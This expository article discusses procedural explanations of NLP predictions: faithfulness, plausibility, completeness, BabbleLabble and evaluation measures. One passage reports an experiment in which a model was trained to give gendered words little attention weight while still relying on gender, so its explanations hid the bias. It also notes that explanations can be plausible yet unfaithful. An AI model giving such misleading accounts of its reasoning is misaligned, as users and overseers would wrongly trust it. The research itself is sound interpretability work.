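# Procedural explanations: step-by-step accounts of a prediction, why they can be faithful, and where they apply

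## Explaining a prediction, and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A procedural explanation of a computer system's output is an ordered set of steps that a person could carry out on the same input to reach the same output. It is one of several kinds of explanation that researchers use in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with text and speech. Most NLP systems today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training. Nobody can simply read those numbers to find out why a system gave one answer and not another. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) contrasts neural networks with decision trees, in which every branching point is a rule that a person can read. Developers want explanations to help them find errors and hidden biases, and people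 who work in medicine, law or finance want them to help judge how far to trust a result.

In this field, a *prediction* is whatever a system outputs for one input, whether or not it concerns the future. A classifier, for instance, takes a sentence and outputs one label from a short list. Suppose a simple classifier labels sentences from film reviews "positive" or "negative". It has a list of praising words (including "good" and "funny") and a list of damning words (including "dull" and "horrendous"). It counts the words from each list that occur in the sentence, and outputs "positive" if there are more praising words and "negative" otherwise. "The plot is dull and I walked out halfway" contains one damning word and no praising words, so the classifier outputs "negative". Explaining this prediction means saying why the sentence received that label.

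### Reasons for a label and accounts of a system

That question is ambiguous. Most people would answer that the reviewer walked out, and that viewers walk out of films they dislike. This is a very good reason to call the sentence negative, but it is a false account of the classifier, because neither list has an entry for walking out and the label would have been the same if the reviewer had stayed to the end. An accurate account would have to mention "dull" and the count.

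*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations used in NLP, most of which came from human annotators justifying the label the dataset treats as true. Researchers train models on these justifications and also score a system's explanation by its agreement with the human one. But the annotators were not describing any system. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a label can have several equally valid justifications, and that a language model may reach it in some other way, such as through an accidental regularity in the data.

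The reasons people give are not a reliable guide even to their own thinking. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) draws on psychology to point out that people who can predict something cannot necessarily explain it. Most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but few could explain in detail why. Tan also cites classic work by Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people's reports on their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate.

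Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) was one of the first AI systems to separate explanation from *justification*, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). A justification, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses the term, gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how the system made it. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a system that justifies its classifications of bird photographs. They contrast identifying a Western Grebe because "filter 2 has a high activation", which describes the network, with citing the bird's red eyes, which describes the evidence. They chose to describe the evidence because it may be more useful to people who know nothing about computer vision. During training, the system was rewarded when a second classifier could identify the species from the generated sentence alone. Mentioning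 the red eyes is therefore rewarded because they distinguish grebes from similar birds, whether or not they played any part in the original classification.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its prediction. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people.

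An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two extremes. A complete printout of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but no audience would find it convincing or even intelligible. If one instead asked the audience which input features would matter most to them, and presented their answer as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely convincing, but it would have nothing to do with the model. Real systems can come close to this second extreme. Jacovi and Goldberg describe designs in which a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, puts a model's decision into words. Such training favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

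They worry most about explanations that are highly plausible but not very faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Lyu and colleagues report that Pruthi and others produced such an explanation in an experiment with attention weights, numbers inside a network that many people read as a measure of how much each word matters. The experimenters trained a model to give very little weight to "he" and "she" while still relying on gender. A user who trusted the weights would have thought the model had no gender bias.

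An implausible explanation alone doesn't show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, an explanation credits a sentiment classifier's output to "the" and "a". Either the explanation is wrong about the classifier, or it is right and the classifier has learned a useless pattern from its data.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though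 the highlights were random in both cases.

### Explanations after the prediction and explanations within it

A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after the prediction, while a *built-in* explanation is produced as part of making it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) formalizes this difference for systems that explain themselves in sentences. Let x be the input, y the prediction and z the explanation. In the predict-then-explain order, the system draws y from the distribution p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). In the explain-then-predict order, it draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z).

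In the predict-then-explain order, changing the explanation z cannot change the prediction y, because y is already fixed. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the same point about language models that explain an answer on request. The model produces the explanation through a further computation that starts from the finished answer and may not involve whatever drove the decision. In the explain-then-predict order, changing z can change y, but it may not, because the model still has the input x and may work from that alone. Siegel and colleagues distinguish "explanatory" faithfulness, where the explanation reflects the decision process, from "causal" faithfulness, where the prediction must also depend on the explanation. Only an explanation that comes before the prediction can be causally faithful. A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, meets this condition,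 but experiments are needed to determine whether the answer depends on it.

A post-hoc explanation can be faithful. Anyone with the two word lists could write an accurate account of the film-review classifier a week after it had run. Building the explanation into the model, on the other hand, does not guarantee faithfulness. In "select-predict" systems, one component selects some words of the input, and a second predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers have accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component provably receives no others. For *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trained a separate classifier to predict such a system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For one system on film reviews, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The selecting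 component may therefore be encoding the label in the pattern of positions, while the user assumes that the prediction was based on the words themselves. The experiment shows only that the design does not rule this out. In their other paper of that year, Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs to be verified.

### Why faithfulness is a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to sorting explanation methods into faithful and unfaithful. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. For some inputs it will therefore differ from that reasoning, and a critic can find a counterexample to any method. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the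 intended use. The argument assumes that the explanation is an approximation. It does not apply to the film-review classifier, because the counting rule is the classifier's whole computation, but a large neural network has no such short description.

Siegel and colleagues use a graded measure of faithfulness. They insert a random adjective or adverb into the input and measure the shift in the model's label probabilities as half the sum of the absolute changes. Then they check whether the model's explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when explanations tend to mention the inserted words that shifted the probabilities more and omit those that had little effect.

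When the largest version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, explained its predictions after making them, it scored 0.411 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another and only 0.083 on multiple-choice common-sense questions. An older test ranked the two tasks in the opposite order. That test counts only the insertions that change the predicted label and measures how often the explanation fails to mention the inserted word, which was 29.3% of the time on the sentence task and 24.1% on the common-sense questions. The common-sense explanations did well on this test because they tended to repeat large parts of the question, and an explanation that copied the entire input would get a perfect result.

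As Sun notes, a model's reasoning is not observable, so every measure of this sort is a proxy with its own assumptions, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions about the same explanations.

### Completeness and simulatability

Suppose the film-review classifier receives "The jokes are not funny and the acting is not good". It finds two words of praise and none of criticism, so it wrongly outputs "positive". The explanation "because 'funny' and 'good' occur in it" is still faithful, because those words did produce the output. It is also useful, because it shows that the classifier ignores "not". An account of why the sentence is actually negative would not explain the classifier's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that explanations in general should cover a model's incorrect predictions just as well as its correct ones.

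The same explanation is also partial. It leaves out the lists, the comparison of the two counts, and what happens when they are equal. An explanation has *completeness* when it leaves no gap between input and prediction that the reader must fill. Lyu and colleagues express a similar idea as covering all the factors relevant to the prediction. (Some authors use the word differently: in *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) it stands for how widely an explanation generalises, for example the share of instances to which it applies.)

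Everyday explanations are almost never complete. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) gives the example of Bert, who wears shorts "because he is in Malta". The listener has to supply the facts that Malta is warm and that people like light clothes in warm places. Explanations also usually name only some of the causes. This does little harm between people, because they fill the gaps in much the same way. With a classifier, the reader may guess wrong. For example, a reader who knows only that "funny" and "good" counted in the sentence's favour will probably assume that "not" counted against it, even if it didn't.

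*Simulatability* is the degree to which a reader can work out the system's output from the explanation. The term can also apply to a whole model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) treats it as transparency of the entire model, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. The 2026 paper limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason. Experimenters commonly test an explanation by asking people to predict the model's output with and without it and measuring the difference in accuracy.

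*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports such tests for five explanation methods on text and tabular data. Only two methods produced clear improvements, each in one setting. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, helped on tabular data, and a method that uses prototypes helped when people had to predict the output for an altered input. Users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

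Explanations can also score well for the wrong reason. Lyu and colleagues warn of label leakage, in which the explanation gives the answer away without explaining it. If explanations containing "not" usually accompany the label "contradiction", a reader can learn to look for "not" and ignore the rest. In the extreme case, the explanation could simply be the label. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models used in place of human readers can bypass the explanations altogether.

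A reader who gets every output right, with no leakage, may still be using different steps from the system's. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which all return the same ordered list for a given input but use different steps to produce it.

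## What makes an explanation procedural

Tan sorts the explanations that people write for NLP datasets into three types by what they convey. *Evidence* is only the parts of the input that support the label. A *proximal mechanism* describes how the label follows from the text, and Tan calls it proximal because it nearly always leaves out some of the steps. A *procedure* gives step-by-step rules that a reader can directly follow.

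Tan's example of a procedure comes from a task in which annotators decide whether two people named in a sentence are married. For a sentence containing "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen", the explanation is that the words "and his wife" appear between the two names. A programmer could write this as a rule and run it on any other sentence. The example of a proximal mechanism concerns the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The explanation is that "it" in the second sentence refers to the album and that "on July 1, 1997" gives the release date. This is convincing but hard to turn into a rule. As Tan notes, the explanation does not define "year" or mention that 1997 is one, and it relies on rules of logic without stating them.

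Tan describes procedures as more explicit and unambiguous than proximal mechanisms, but possible only for some tasks. Procedures are essentially instructions, and Tan cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who distinguishes knowing how to follow instructions from having an explanation.

Tan finds five datasets of procedures. Annotators wrote free text for two of them, Srivastava and others' dataset on learning concepts and Hancock and others' on the marriage task. The other three concern question answering and have a fixed structure. Lamm and others recorded which expressions refer to the same thing. Ye and others asked annotators to explain how to locate the answer in a passage, using only expressions from a table. For StrategyQA, Geva and others had annotators break a yes-or-no question into smaller steps. The more usual grouping, which Siegel and colleagues take from Wiegreffe and Marasović,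 sorts explanations by form into highlights, free text and structured explanations. Tan's five datasets fall into the last two groups, so procedures do not correspond to a single form.

It is not always clear why a dataset falls inside or outside the procedural category. Wang and others gave annotators a list of permitted operations, and Ye and others did something similar, yet Tan classifies the explanations from Wang and others as proximal mechanisms. Papanikolaou (2021), in *Teach me how to Label*, groups both datasets together as work that converts explanations into executable logical forms.

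Tan does not claim that procedures are faithful or complete. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* reads Tan as saying that human explanations for most tasks lack "valid and complete reasoning paths", but it does not follow that procedures have them. Others make stronger claims, about models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) says that an ideal chain of thought would be complete and faithful, mirroring the decision process one-to-one, and adds that nobody trains current models to write down every internal step. Lyu's thesis on explanations generated by language models claims that one design "ensures the faithfulness of explanations". In that design, a model translates the question into symbolic form and a separate solver works out the answer. Lyu's claim rests on how the system runs, whereas Tan's category depends only on what the explanation contains.

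### Four conditions

A sharper definition has to look at the individual steps. Let x be the input and y the prediction. An explanation of y is procedural if it is a sequence of n steps, where step i applies an operation to some material and produces a result rᵢ, and if the steps meet four conditions:

1. Each step is a basic operation with a fixed meaning, so that anyone who applies it to the same material gets the same result.
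2. Each step uses only the input x and the results r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁ of earlier steps.
3. The last result, rₙ, is the prediction y.
4. Each operation is one that a person understands, including what the things it works on stand for.

The film-review classifier has an explanation of this kind. For "The plot is dull and I walked out halfway", the steps are to count the praising words (0) and the damning words (1), compare the two numbers, and output "negative". The explanation has to include both word lists. Without them, a reader would have to guess which words to count, and so would be using something other than the input and earlier results. "Count the words that sound positive" would also be too vague, because two readers may disagree about "predictable" or "harmless".

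When a neural network processes an input, it carries out a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple functions, known as the *forward pass*. An engineer could list them all in order, with every number involved. This list would meet the other three conditions, because operations such as multiplication have fixed meanings, each line uses only the input, the network's stored numbers and earlier results, and the last line gives the output. The fourth condition is needed because nobody would learn from such a list why the network classified a review as negative.

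Length is part of the problem. A language model with seven billion parameters performs very roughly seven billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it processes, and a person doing one per second would need more than two hundred years. But a network with only twenty parameters would be no easier to understand. One line of its computation might be 0.83 × −1.47 = −1.2201. Any reader can check the arithmetic, but 0.83 does not stand for anything the reader could name, whereas the 1 in the film-review procedure is the number of damning words. This is why the fourth condition covers both the operation and what it works on. The condition also makes the definition relative to a reader, and to some extent a matter of degree.

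*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* proposes simulatability as a looser standard for practical use. Unlike the four conditions, it allows readers to fill gaps in an explanation from their own knowledge.

The conditions do not require the prediction to be correct. They also do not require the system to have carried out the steps, so a procedural explanation can be unfaithful. Some worthless procedures also meet the conditions. For example, "Whatever the sentence is, output 'negative'" has a fixed meaning, needs only the input, is easy to understand, and ends in the right output for the review above. Applying it to other reviews reveals the problem, which is possible because a procedure, unlike a list of highlighted words, can be run on inputs it was not written for.

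### BabbleLabble: from a sentence to a function

*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) describes BabbleLabble, a system that uses this. It turns annotators' reasons for a few labels into small programs, then runs the programs on thousands of unlabelled sentences. The marriage dataset in Tan's list comes from this paper.

In one of their examples, an annotator reads about Joan Ridsdale, a payroll administrator who received a large tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". The annotator marks Ridsdale and Gordon as married, explaining that the phrase "her husband" is within three words of person 2, the second name in the sentence. This explanation corresponds to a three-step function that takes the text within three words of the second name, checks whether it contains "her husband", and outputs 1 for "married" if it does or 0 to abstain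 if it doesn't. Other functions output −1 for "not married". All three steps meet the four conditions.

A parser converts the sentence into the function. It uses about 200 rule templates to replace words with symbols and combine the symbols into larger expressions, and it can skip words it does not recognise. The templates cover operations such as comparing numbers, counting, checking whether a word starts with certain letters, and measuring the distance between two words. Before the annotators wrote their reasons, Hancock and colleagues showed them these operations with examples.

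The parser returns every reading it can find, and most are wrong. From 30 explanations for the marriage task it produced 156 functions, of which 10% were correct. A set of filters then removes as many wrong ones as possible without any further labels:

- One filter runs each function on the sentence that the annotator was explaining and discards it if it does not return the annotator's label. The word "right" in "right before", for example, can mean "immediately" or "to the right". If the phrase in question stands to the left of the name, the second reading gives the wrong result and drops out.
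- Others discard functions that give the same label to every sentence, and functions that duplicate or closely track another one.
- If several functions from one explanation survive, the system keeps the one that applies to the fewest sentences.

For the marriage task, 19 functions remained, and 84% of them were correct. The filter against constant functions removes the worthless procedure described above, "always output 'negative'", because it returns the same label for every sentence.

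The surviving functions then vote on each unlabelled sentence. Because some functions are more reliable than others, Hancock and colleagues' system weights their votes. It estimates a weight wᵢ for each function from how often it agrees and conflicts with the others, without using any true labels. Let λᵢ be the output of function i for a given sentence (1, −1 or 0). In their model, the logarithm of the odds in favour of "married" is the weighted sum w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ. Suppose two functions with weights 0.8 and 0.5 vote for "married", and one with weight 1.0 votes against. The sum is 0.3, which gives a probability of about 57%.

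Finally, the system trains a classifier on the sentences and these probabilities. The table gives F1 scores for the marriage task and two biomedical tasks: whether a sentence suggests that a chemical causes a disease, and whether an enzyme called a kinase acts on a protein. An F1 score combines the share of reported pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the system reports, on a scale up to 100.

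| Task | Classifier trained on 30 labels | Votes from 30 explanations | Classifier trained on the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 15.5 | 46.5 | 50.1 |
| Chemical and disease | 32.1 | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Protein and kinase | 39.3 | 40.6 | 47.3 |
| Average | 28.9 | 42.3 | 46.6 |

Thirty explanations thus produced far higher scores than thirty labels (46.6 against 28.9 on average). Matching those scores with labels alone took over 5 times as many inputs on the protein task and over 100 times as many on the marriage task. Hancock and colleagues call this 5 to 100 times "faster", but they are comparing the number of inputs, not the time taken. Writing 30 explanations took as long as assigning 60 labels, so the saving in time is about half as large. The advantage disappears with enough labels. A classifier trained on 1,000 labels scored 57.6 on the protein task, about ten points more than BabbleLabble.

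Someone unfamiliar with the system produced the explanations for the chemical task by translating existing Python functions into English, rather than writing them while reading the sentences. The parser then translated the English back into functions.

Translating a sentence into exactly the right function is difficult in general. Papanikolaou trained versions of T5, a language model, to write such functions from descriptions, using 193 pairs. The best version was only about 5% accurate. A simple parser was enough for BabbleLabble because its filters removed over 95% of the wrong functions, and the wrong ones that remained were nearly as accurate as the correct ones. When Hancock and colleagues replaced the parser's output with perfect translations made by hand, the average score rose only from 46.6 to 46.8.

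### What the annotators' rules explain

The rules do not seem to describe how the annotators decided. One annotator justified a "married" label by pointing out that "husband" occurs right before the first name. The correct translation of this rule was 13.6% accurate, while a version that looked before the second name instead was 66.2% accurate. Hancock and colleagues searched for functions that differed from a correct translation in only one element, and found a more accurate one 57% of the time. The annotators are unlikely to have labelled sentences by a rule that is wrong in most cases. They more probably understood the sentence, saw that the two people were married, and then looked for something in the wording that a program could check.

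The rules explain the votes because someone who has the functions and their weights can run each function on a sentence, add up the weighted outputs and get the same probability as the system. One of the protein rules looks for "Ser" or "Tyr" within ten characters of the protein's name, and a reader can apply it without knowing that these are short for two amino acids.

But the rules do not explain the predictions of the classifier trained on those votes, because the classifier never runs the functions. It learns its own weights for word sequences and grammatical features of the sentence, including some that no annotator mentioned. In the chemical task, two of its most heavily weighted features were the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of" between the chemical and the disease. None of these words occurs in any of the explanations. The classifier also labels sentences on which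 every function abstains, where there is no rule to cite. Its average score was 4.3 points higher than that of the votes alone, and Hancock and colleagues attribute the gain to these additional features. A procedural explanation of the classifier would have to list its own features and weights, which is possible in principle because it is a simple weighted sum.

Recent systems that include a language model have a similar division. In *MARS* (2026), a language model makes claims about a possibly malicious program, and a fixed policy outside the model computes a score from the category and severity of each claim. Anyone can inspect the claims and replay the calculation. *MARS* states that this does not show whether the claims are correct or how the model produced them, and that the model may produce different claims when called again. In *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), a system called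 REFLEX collects a language model's beliefs, uses a solver to find a self-consistent set among them, and bases its answer on that set. The explanation is meant to be faithful to the overall system's prediction, but the paper likewise makes no claim about the reasoning inside the language model.

Whether the steps use "only the input" therefore depends on what counts as the input. If the input to *MARS* is the list of claims, its scoring rule is a procedural explanation of the score. If the input is the suspicious program, the explanation has a gap at the beginning, because producing the claims is not a basic operation.

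### Decision trees, recipes and algebra

A path through a decision tree is a clear example of a procedural explanation. Suppose a bank's tree first tests whether the applicant's income is above a certain amount, then whether the applicant missed a payment last year, and ends in "refuse". The results of these tests, in order, meet all four conditions. The path leaves out the branches the applicant did not reach, but this creates no gap, because those branches play no part in the prediction. The path would fail only if the tests used quantities that mean nothing to a person, as in "is component 17 above 0.4?".

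The path is faithful as long as the tree makes the prediction. *ReSS* (2026) uses a decision tree, which it describes as explainable and faithful, to train a language model that writes out reasoning and then predicts. It does not assume that the model's reasoning is also explainable and faithful, so it runs three tests. One hides the features the reasoning does not mention and measures how accurate the new predictions are. Another hides the features it does mention, which should make the predictions worse. A third looks for steps that contradict the input. Even if the model's text reads exactly like a path through the tree and meets the four conditions, it may still need these tests.

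A recipe is not a procedural explanation, because its steps produce a dish rather than a prediction. Many recipes also contain steps like "season to taste", which have no fixed meaning. Instructions for reproducing a model's output come closer. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), one language-model agent writes explanations of another model's outcomes, and a second agent predicts the outcomes by executing the instructions in those explanations. That alone doesn't make the explanations procedural. A language model can act on vague instructions that no ordinary program could run, and the second agent also receives training data, so its predictions may depend on more than the input and the written steps.

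Algebra is harder to classify. Tan puts the solutions to algebra problems collected by Ling and others (2017) under proximal mechanisms without giving a reason, although a worked solution seems to be a model of step-by-step explanation. Take the problem "A coat costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" A typical solution is "Let p be the original price. Then 0.8p = 40, so p = 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50." Everything after the equation is procedural, because division has a fixed meaning, uses numbers already on the page, and gives the answer. But the equation comes from reading the problem. The solver has to know that a discount reduces the price and that the 20% refers to the original price. No basic operation turns the words into 0.8p = 40. Moving from ordinary language to a formula is a *translation step*, and the solution shows only its result.

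On a strict reading, the solution is a procedural explanation of why the equation yields 50, but not of the answer to the word problem, so Tan's classification is right. Other solutions may fail for a simpler reason, such as omitting the algebra between an equation and its answer.

Tan writes that the difference between a procedure and a proximal mechanism "can be subtle" in question answering. Tan distinguishes them by whether the explanations are meant to give explicit step-by-step guides directly grounded in the input. For example, Inoue and others asked annotators to describe how they reached the answer, with each reasoning step in a simple subject-verb-object form, and Tan counts the results as proximal mechanisms. Ye and others asked annotators to explain how to locate the answer from phrases that occur in both the question and the passage, and Tan counts the results as procedures.

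Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born. An explanation of the first sort might be "Ann Lee directed the film. Ann Lee was born in Norway." The reader has to work out how these facts combine. An explanation of the second sort might be "Find the name after 'directed by', find the sentence with that name and 'born in', and output the place that follows." Both use the same information, and adding one instruction on how to combine the facts would bring the first much closer to the second. But only the second works, as written, on a passage about another film.

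Tan's test depends on what the explanation is for, while the four conditions depend on what each step requires of the person or program carrying it out, so the two can classify the same explanation differently. A guide can be explicit, grounded in the input and divided into steps, as in StrategyQA, and still contain a step on which two careful readers would reach different results.

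## How procedural explanations compare with other kinds

Tan's marriage example begins "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen were spotted in New York City". Suppose a neural classifier receives this sentence and outputs "married" for the two people. The table gives six explanations of that prediction. The procedure is Tan's, and everything else in the table, including the scores, is invented for illustration.

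| Kind | Explanation of "married" | What the reader still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight | "and his wife" | How these words lead to the label |
| Feature attribution | "wife" 0.40, "his" 0.20, "and" 0.05, "City" −0.01 | Whether the words count separately or only in combination |
| Counterfactual | With "sister" in place of "wife", the output would be "not married" | Which other changes would flip the label |
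| Similar training example | "Paul Reed and his wife Ann Cole opened the shop", labelled "married" | In what respect the two sentences are alike |
| Free-text reason | "A man's wife is the woman he is married to, and Bündchen is Brady's wife" | How the classifier gets from the wording to "Bündchen is Brady's wife" |
| Procedure | Check whether the words "and his wife" are between the two names, and if so output "married" | Nothing, if these are the classifier's own steps |

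The same highlighted words appear in a different sentence, "Tom Brady and his wife met Gisele Bündchen in New York City," where Bündchen is no longer the wife. A reader who has only the highlight or the scores cannot tell whether the classifier would still make the same prediction. A reader who has the procedure can tell that it would, because "and his wife" is still between the names. But this helps only if the classifier actually follows the procedure. The labelling functions in BabbleLabble do, but for a neural classifier the rule is a guess, and a precise guess is easier to get wrong than a vague one.

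### Highlights and the missing link

Tan argues that "evidence alone does not *explain*", because it does not show how the marked words lead to the label. Abzianidze (2023) makes the same objection in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* with a harder example. One sentence states that drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease work best when people take them early. A second sentence, which follows from the first, states that drugs treat Alzheimer's disease. Highlighting the important words in both sentences does not show why the second follows. Adding that "slow down" implies "treat" helps, but leaves out most of the reasoning.

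Readers don't need to be told what "wife" has to do with marriage, but they supply that link from their own knowledge of English, and the classifier may have used a different one.

A highlight can show which words a classifier had available. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) guarantees this with a select-predict system called FRESH. One model, trained on full texts, scores each word's importance. A selector uses the scores to choose a short snippet, and a separately trained classifier receives only that snippet. The guarantee doesn't require the scores to be faithful or the classifier to be simple.

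The guarantee does not cover how the classifier uses those words, and the selection itself may encode the label, as Jacovi and Goldberg's experiment with word positions suggested.

Highlighting parts of a text cannot explain a label that depends on something being absent. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a dataset of online comments in which annotators mark personal attacks. A comment gets the label "no attack" because it contains nothing offensive, so there is nothing to highlight. Hancock and colleagues note that highlighting also cannot express conditions such as "at least two of these words occur". A procedure can express both kinds of condition by searching and counting. When the film-review classifier finds no listed words and outputs "negative", its steps explain that label as well as they explain any other.

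### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Researchers usually test highlights and attributions by changing the input and watching the output. Let s(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label for the full input x. Two common measures for a highlight are:

- *Sufficiency*: s(x) minus the probability when the classifier receives only the highlighted words. A low value is better, because it means those words are nearly enough.
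- *Comprehensiveness*: s(x) minus the probability when the classifier receives everything except the highlighted words. A high value is better, because it means the prediction depended on them.

Suppose the classifier gives "married" a probability of 0.95 for the Brady sentence, and compare two possible highlights. These figures are invented too.

| Highlight | Probability with only these words | Probability without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
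|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wife" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| "and his" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

By sufficiency, "wife" is the more faithful highlight. By comprehensiveness, it is "and his".

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third, *infidelity*, which applies to attributions. If φ is the list of scores and I is a change to the input, the predicted fall in probability is φ·I. Infidelity is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², the squared gap between the predicted and the actual fall. In the invented example, the predicted fall from deleting "wife" is 0.40 and the actual fall is 0.25. For deleting "and his", the predicted fall is 0.25 and the actual fall is 0.45. The squared gaps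 are 0.0225 and 0.04, so the infidelity over these two changes is about 0.03.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight such criteria in a common form and find that they differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the criteria disagree because each tests a different reading of a highlight, not because of measurement error. A highlight could mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words or that those words are enough to produce it. The right criterion therefore depends on what people use the explanation for.

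Their case study is American credit law. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the law requires what Tan calls evidence but does not require a procedure.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons. It replaces the applicant's values with those of an approved reference profile, one factor at a time, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order of replacement. The factors with the largest averages go into the notice. Shanklin and colleagues show that using this method means adopting a particular criterion of faithfulness, and that the legal setting supports only some of the choices behind it. Their argument is conceptual and covers only highlights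 and attributions. They show that reversals can happen but do not establish how often.

Procedures leave less room for this kind of dispute because they specify what happens to an input. Anyone can delete "wife" from the sentence, apply the marriage rule, and compare the result with the classifier's. Evaluators still have to choose whether to test for agreement between the outputs or between the steps.

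### Changed inputs and similar examples

A counterfactual is the easiest of these explanations to check. One replaces "wife" with "sister" and runs the classifier again. If the output is "not married", the explanation is true.

A counterfactual explanation is also a claim about a single edit. Which edit is smallest depends on how size is measured. Changing "wife" to "ex-wife" adds three characters, while changing it to "sister" replaces the whole word, and the two edits suggest different things about what the classifier has learned. Researchers can look for counterfactuals in any task where they can edit the input and rerun the system, although Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that edits may be hard to interpret in complex tasks, as highlights are.

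Readers can derive counterfactuals from a procedure. For example, anyone who has the marriage rule can work out that it will stop returning "married" after any edit that removes "and his wife" from between the names. But a short list of such edits and their results would not be enough to reconstruct the rule, because many other rules would give the same results.

The rule covers far fewer sentences, though. It gives no answer for "Brady married Bündchen", while a counterfactual can explain any output of the classifier.

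Methods that cite similar training examples look for sentences that the model represents in a similar way to the input. Lyu and colleagues classify these methods as post-hoc and as requiring access to the model's internals. They suit any model whose training data people can read, including models for tasks where nobody could state a rule. But they don't show the reader which resemblance mattered. For example, the sentences about Paul Reed and Brady both contain "and his wife", contain two full names, and describe something the couple did.

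Resemblance also doesn't show that the training example influenced the prediction. A direct test is to remove the example, retrain the classifier and see whether the prediction changes. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and the prediction might stay the same anyway because of the many remaining examples.

### Free-text reasons

Free-text reasons can include knowledge that isn't in the input, such as what a wife is, and people can write them for almost any task. The best-known collection is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which covers the task of deciding whether one sentence, the *premise*, implies another, the *hypothesis* (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers explained the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. They first highlighted the important words, then wrote a reason using at least half of them. The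 website rejected reasons that merely copied either sentence.

Many of the reasons still explain very little. Tan picks out two:

- The premise is "Men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival", and the hypothesis is "Men are attending a festival". The reason is "The men are attending the festival", which repeats the hypothesis.
- The premise describes several bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is "The bikers are on a stone road". The annotator wrote that the presence of spectators implies a bike competition. This doesn't follow, and the hypothesis does not mention a competition.

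Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 reasons by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall but 19.55% for entailment. Some of the faulty reasons covered only one of several necessary points. In other cases, the hypothesis was almost a part of the premise, and the annotators simply repeated it. Much of a step-by-step procedure for these pairs would be matching words, but matching words alone is not enough. The rule "output 'entailment' if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise" would wrongly conclude "the man bit the dog" from "the dog bit the man".

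Even a true reason may not determine the label. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". The reader has to work out how the reason applies to each pair of sentences.

They also trained neural networks to write reasons. One network predicted the label and then explained it. It got 83.96% of labels right, but among the correctly labelled pairs in a sample of 100, only 34.68% of its reasons were correct. In another design, one network wrote a reason and a second predicted the label from that reason alone. The best version of this design got slightly fewer labels right (81.71%), but 64.27% of its reasons were correct.

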